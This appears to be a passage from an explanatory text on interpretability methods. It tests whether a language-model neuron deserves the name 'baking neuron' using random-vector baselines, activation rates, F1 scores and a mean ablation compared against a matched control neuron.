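| Words that fit the best theme, out of 20 | 12 | average of 4 and maximum of 9 for 39 random vectors |
| New sentences on which it is active | 62 of 100 about baking | 8 of 100 about other cooking |
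| Active positions in ordinary text that concern baking | 35 of 100 | 1 of 100 for random positions |
| Fall in the lead of baking words after ablation | 0.30 | 0.04 for a matched neuron |

For the random-vector baseline, the researchers draw 39 vectors from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as the layer's value vectors, so they are about as likely as real neurons to pick up clusters from W_U and tokens with long vectors. They project the 39 random vectors and the real one with a centred W_U, merge different spellings of the same word and keep the top 20 words for each vector.

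One test compares a neuron's list of top tokens with the lists from 39 random vectors. People name the best theme in each list and count the words that fit it, without knowing which list comes from the neuron. If the neuron were no different from the random vectors, its list would have a 1 in 40 (2.5%) chance of coming first. This calculation is wrong if the researchers searched the layer for a good list. About 250 of 10,000 random vectors would also reach the top 2.5%, so researchers should compare the best neuron in a layer of 10,000 with the best of 10,000 random vectors.

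Before testing the name on new inputs, the researchers define baking as making bread, cakes or pastry in an oven. They collect sentences about baking and other kinds of cooking from recipes, novels and online forums. Other cooking is the comparison because it is the most likely to be confused with baking. The neuron is active on 62% of the baking sentences and 8% of the others, but only 35% of its activity in ordinary text concerns baking. In Huang and colleagues' test, rates of 62% and 35% would give an F1 score of about 0.45, so the name is informative but leaves out most of what activates the neuron.

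For the ablation, the researchers use new baking texts and replace the neuron's activation with its average wherever the neuron is active. They measure the logit lead of the listed baking words over other plausible next words, which removes any shift shared by all logits. The lead falls by 0.30, close to the direct effect of 0.34 calculated with W_U, so later components don't cancel much of that effect.

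The control is another neuron from the same layer, active at the same positions, with no baking words in its list. Its output changes by a vector of the same length as the first neuron's, a condition that some feature ablations have not met. Removing the control lowers the lead by only 0.04, so general disturbance can't explain most of the result. Removal sets each neuron to its average activation because an artificial value could activate a pathway that the model normally doesn't use.

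The researchers also choose the texts before seeing any results and report the effect for each source separately. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* notes that the average effect of an ablation can depend on the dataset. If the fall of 0.30 came entirely from recipes, the neuron might be responding to the recipe format.

If the effect appears in all three sources, the researchers can say that the neuron makes baking words more likely in baking texts. A fall of 0.30 in the lead reduces the odds of a baking word relative to the alternatives by about a quarter. They still can't call it a baking neuron, because about two thirds of its activity occurs in other texts. Repeating the ablation on those texts would show whether the neuron also makes baking words more likely there, or whether its main effect is one that can't be read from the top of the list.
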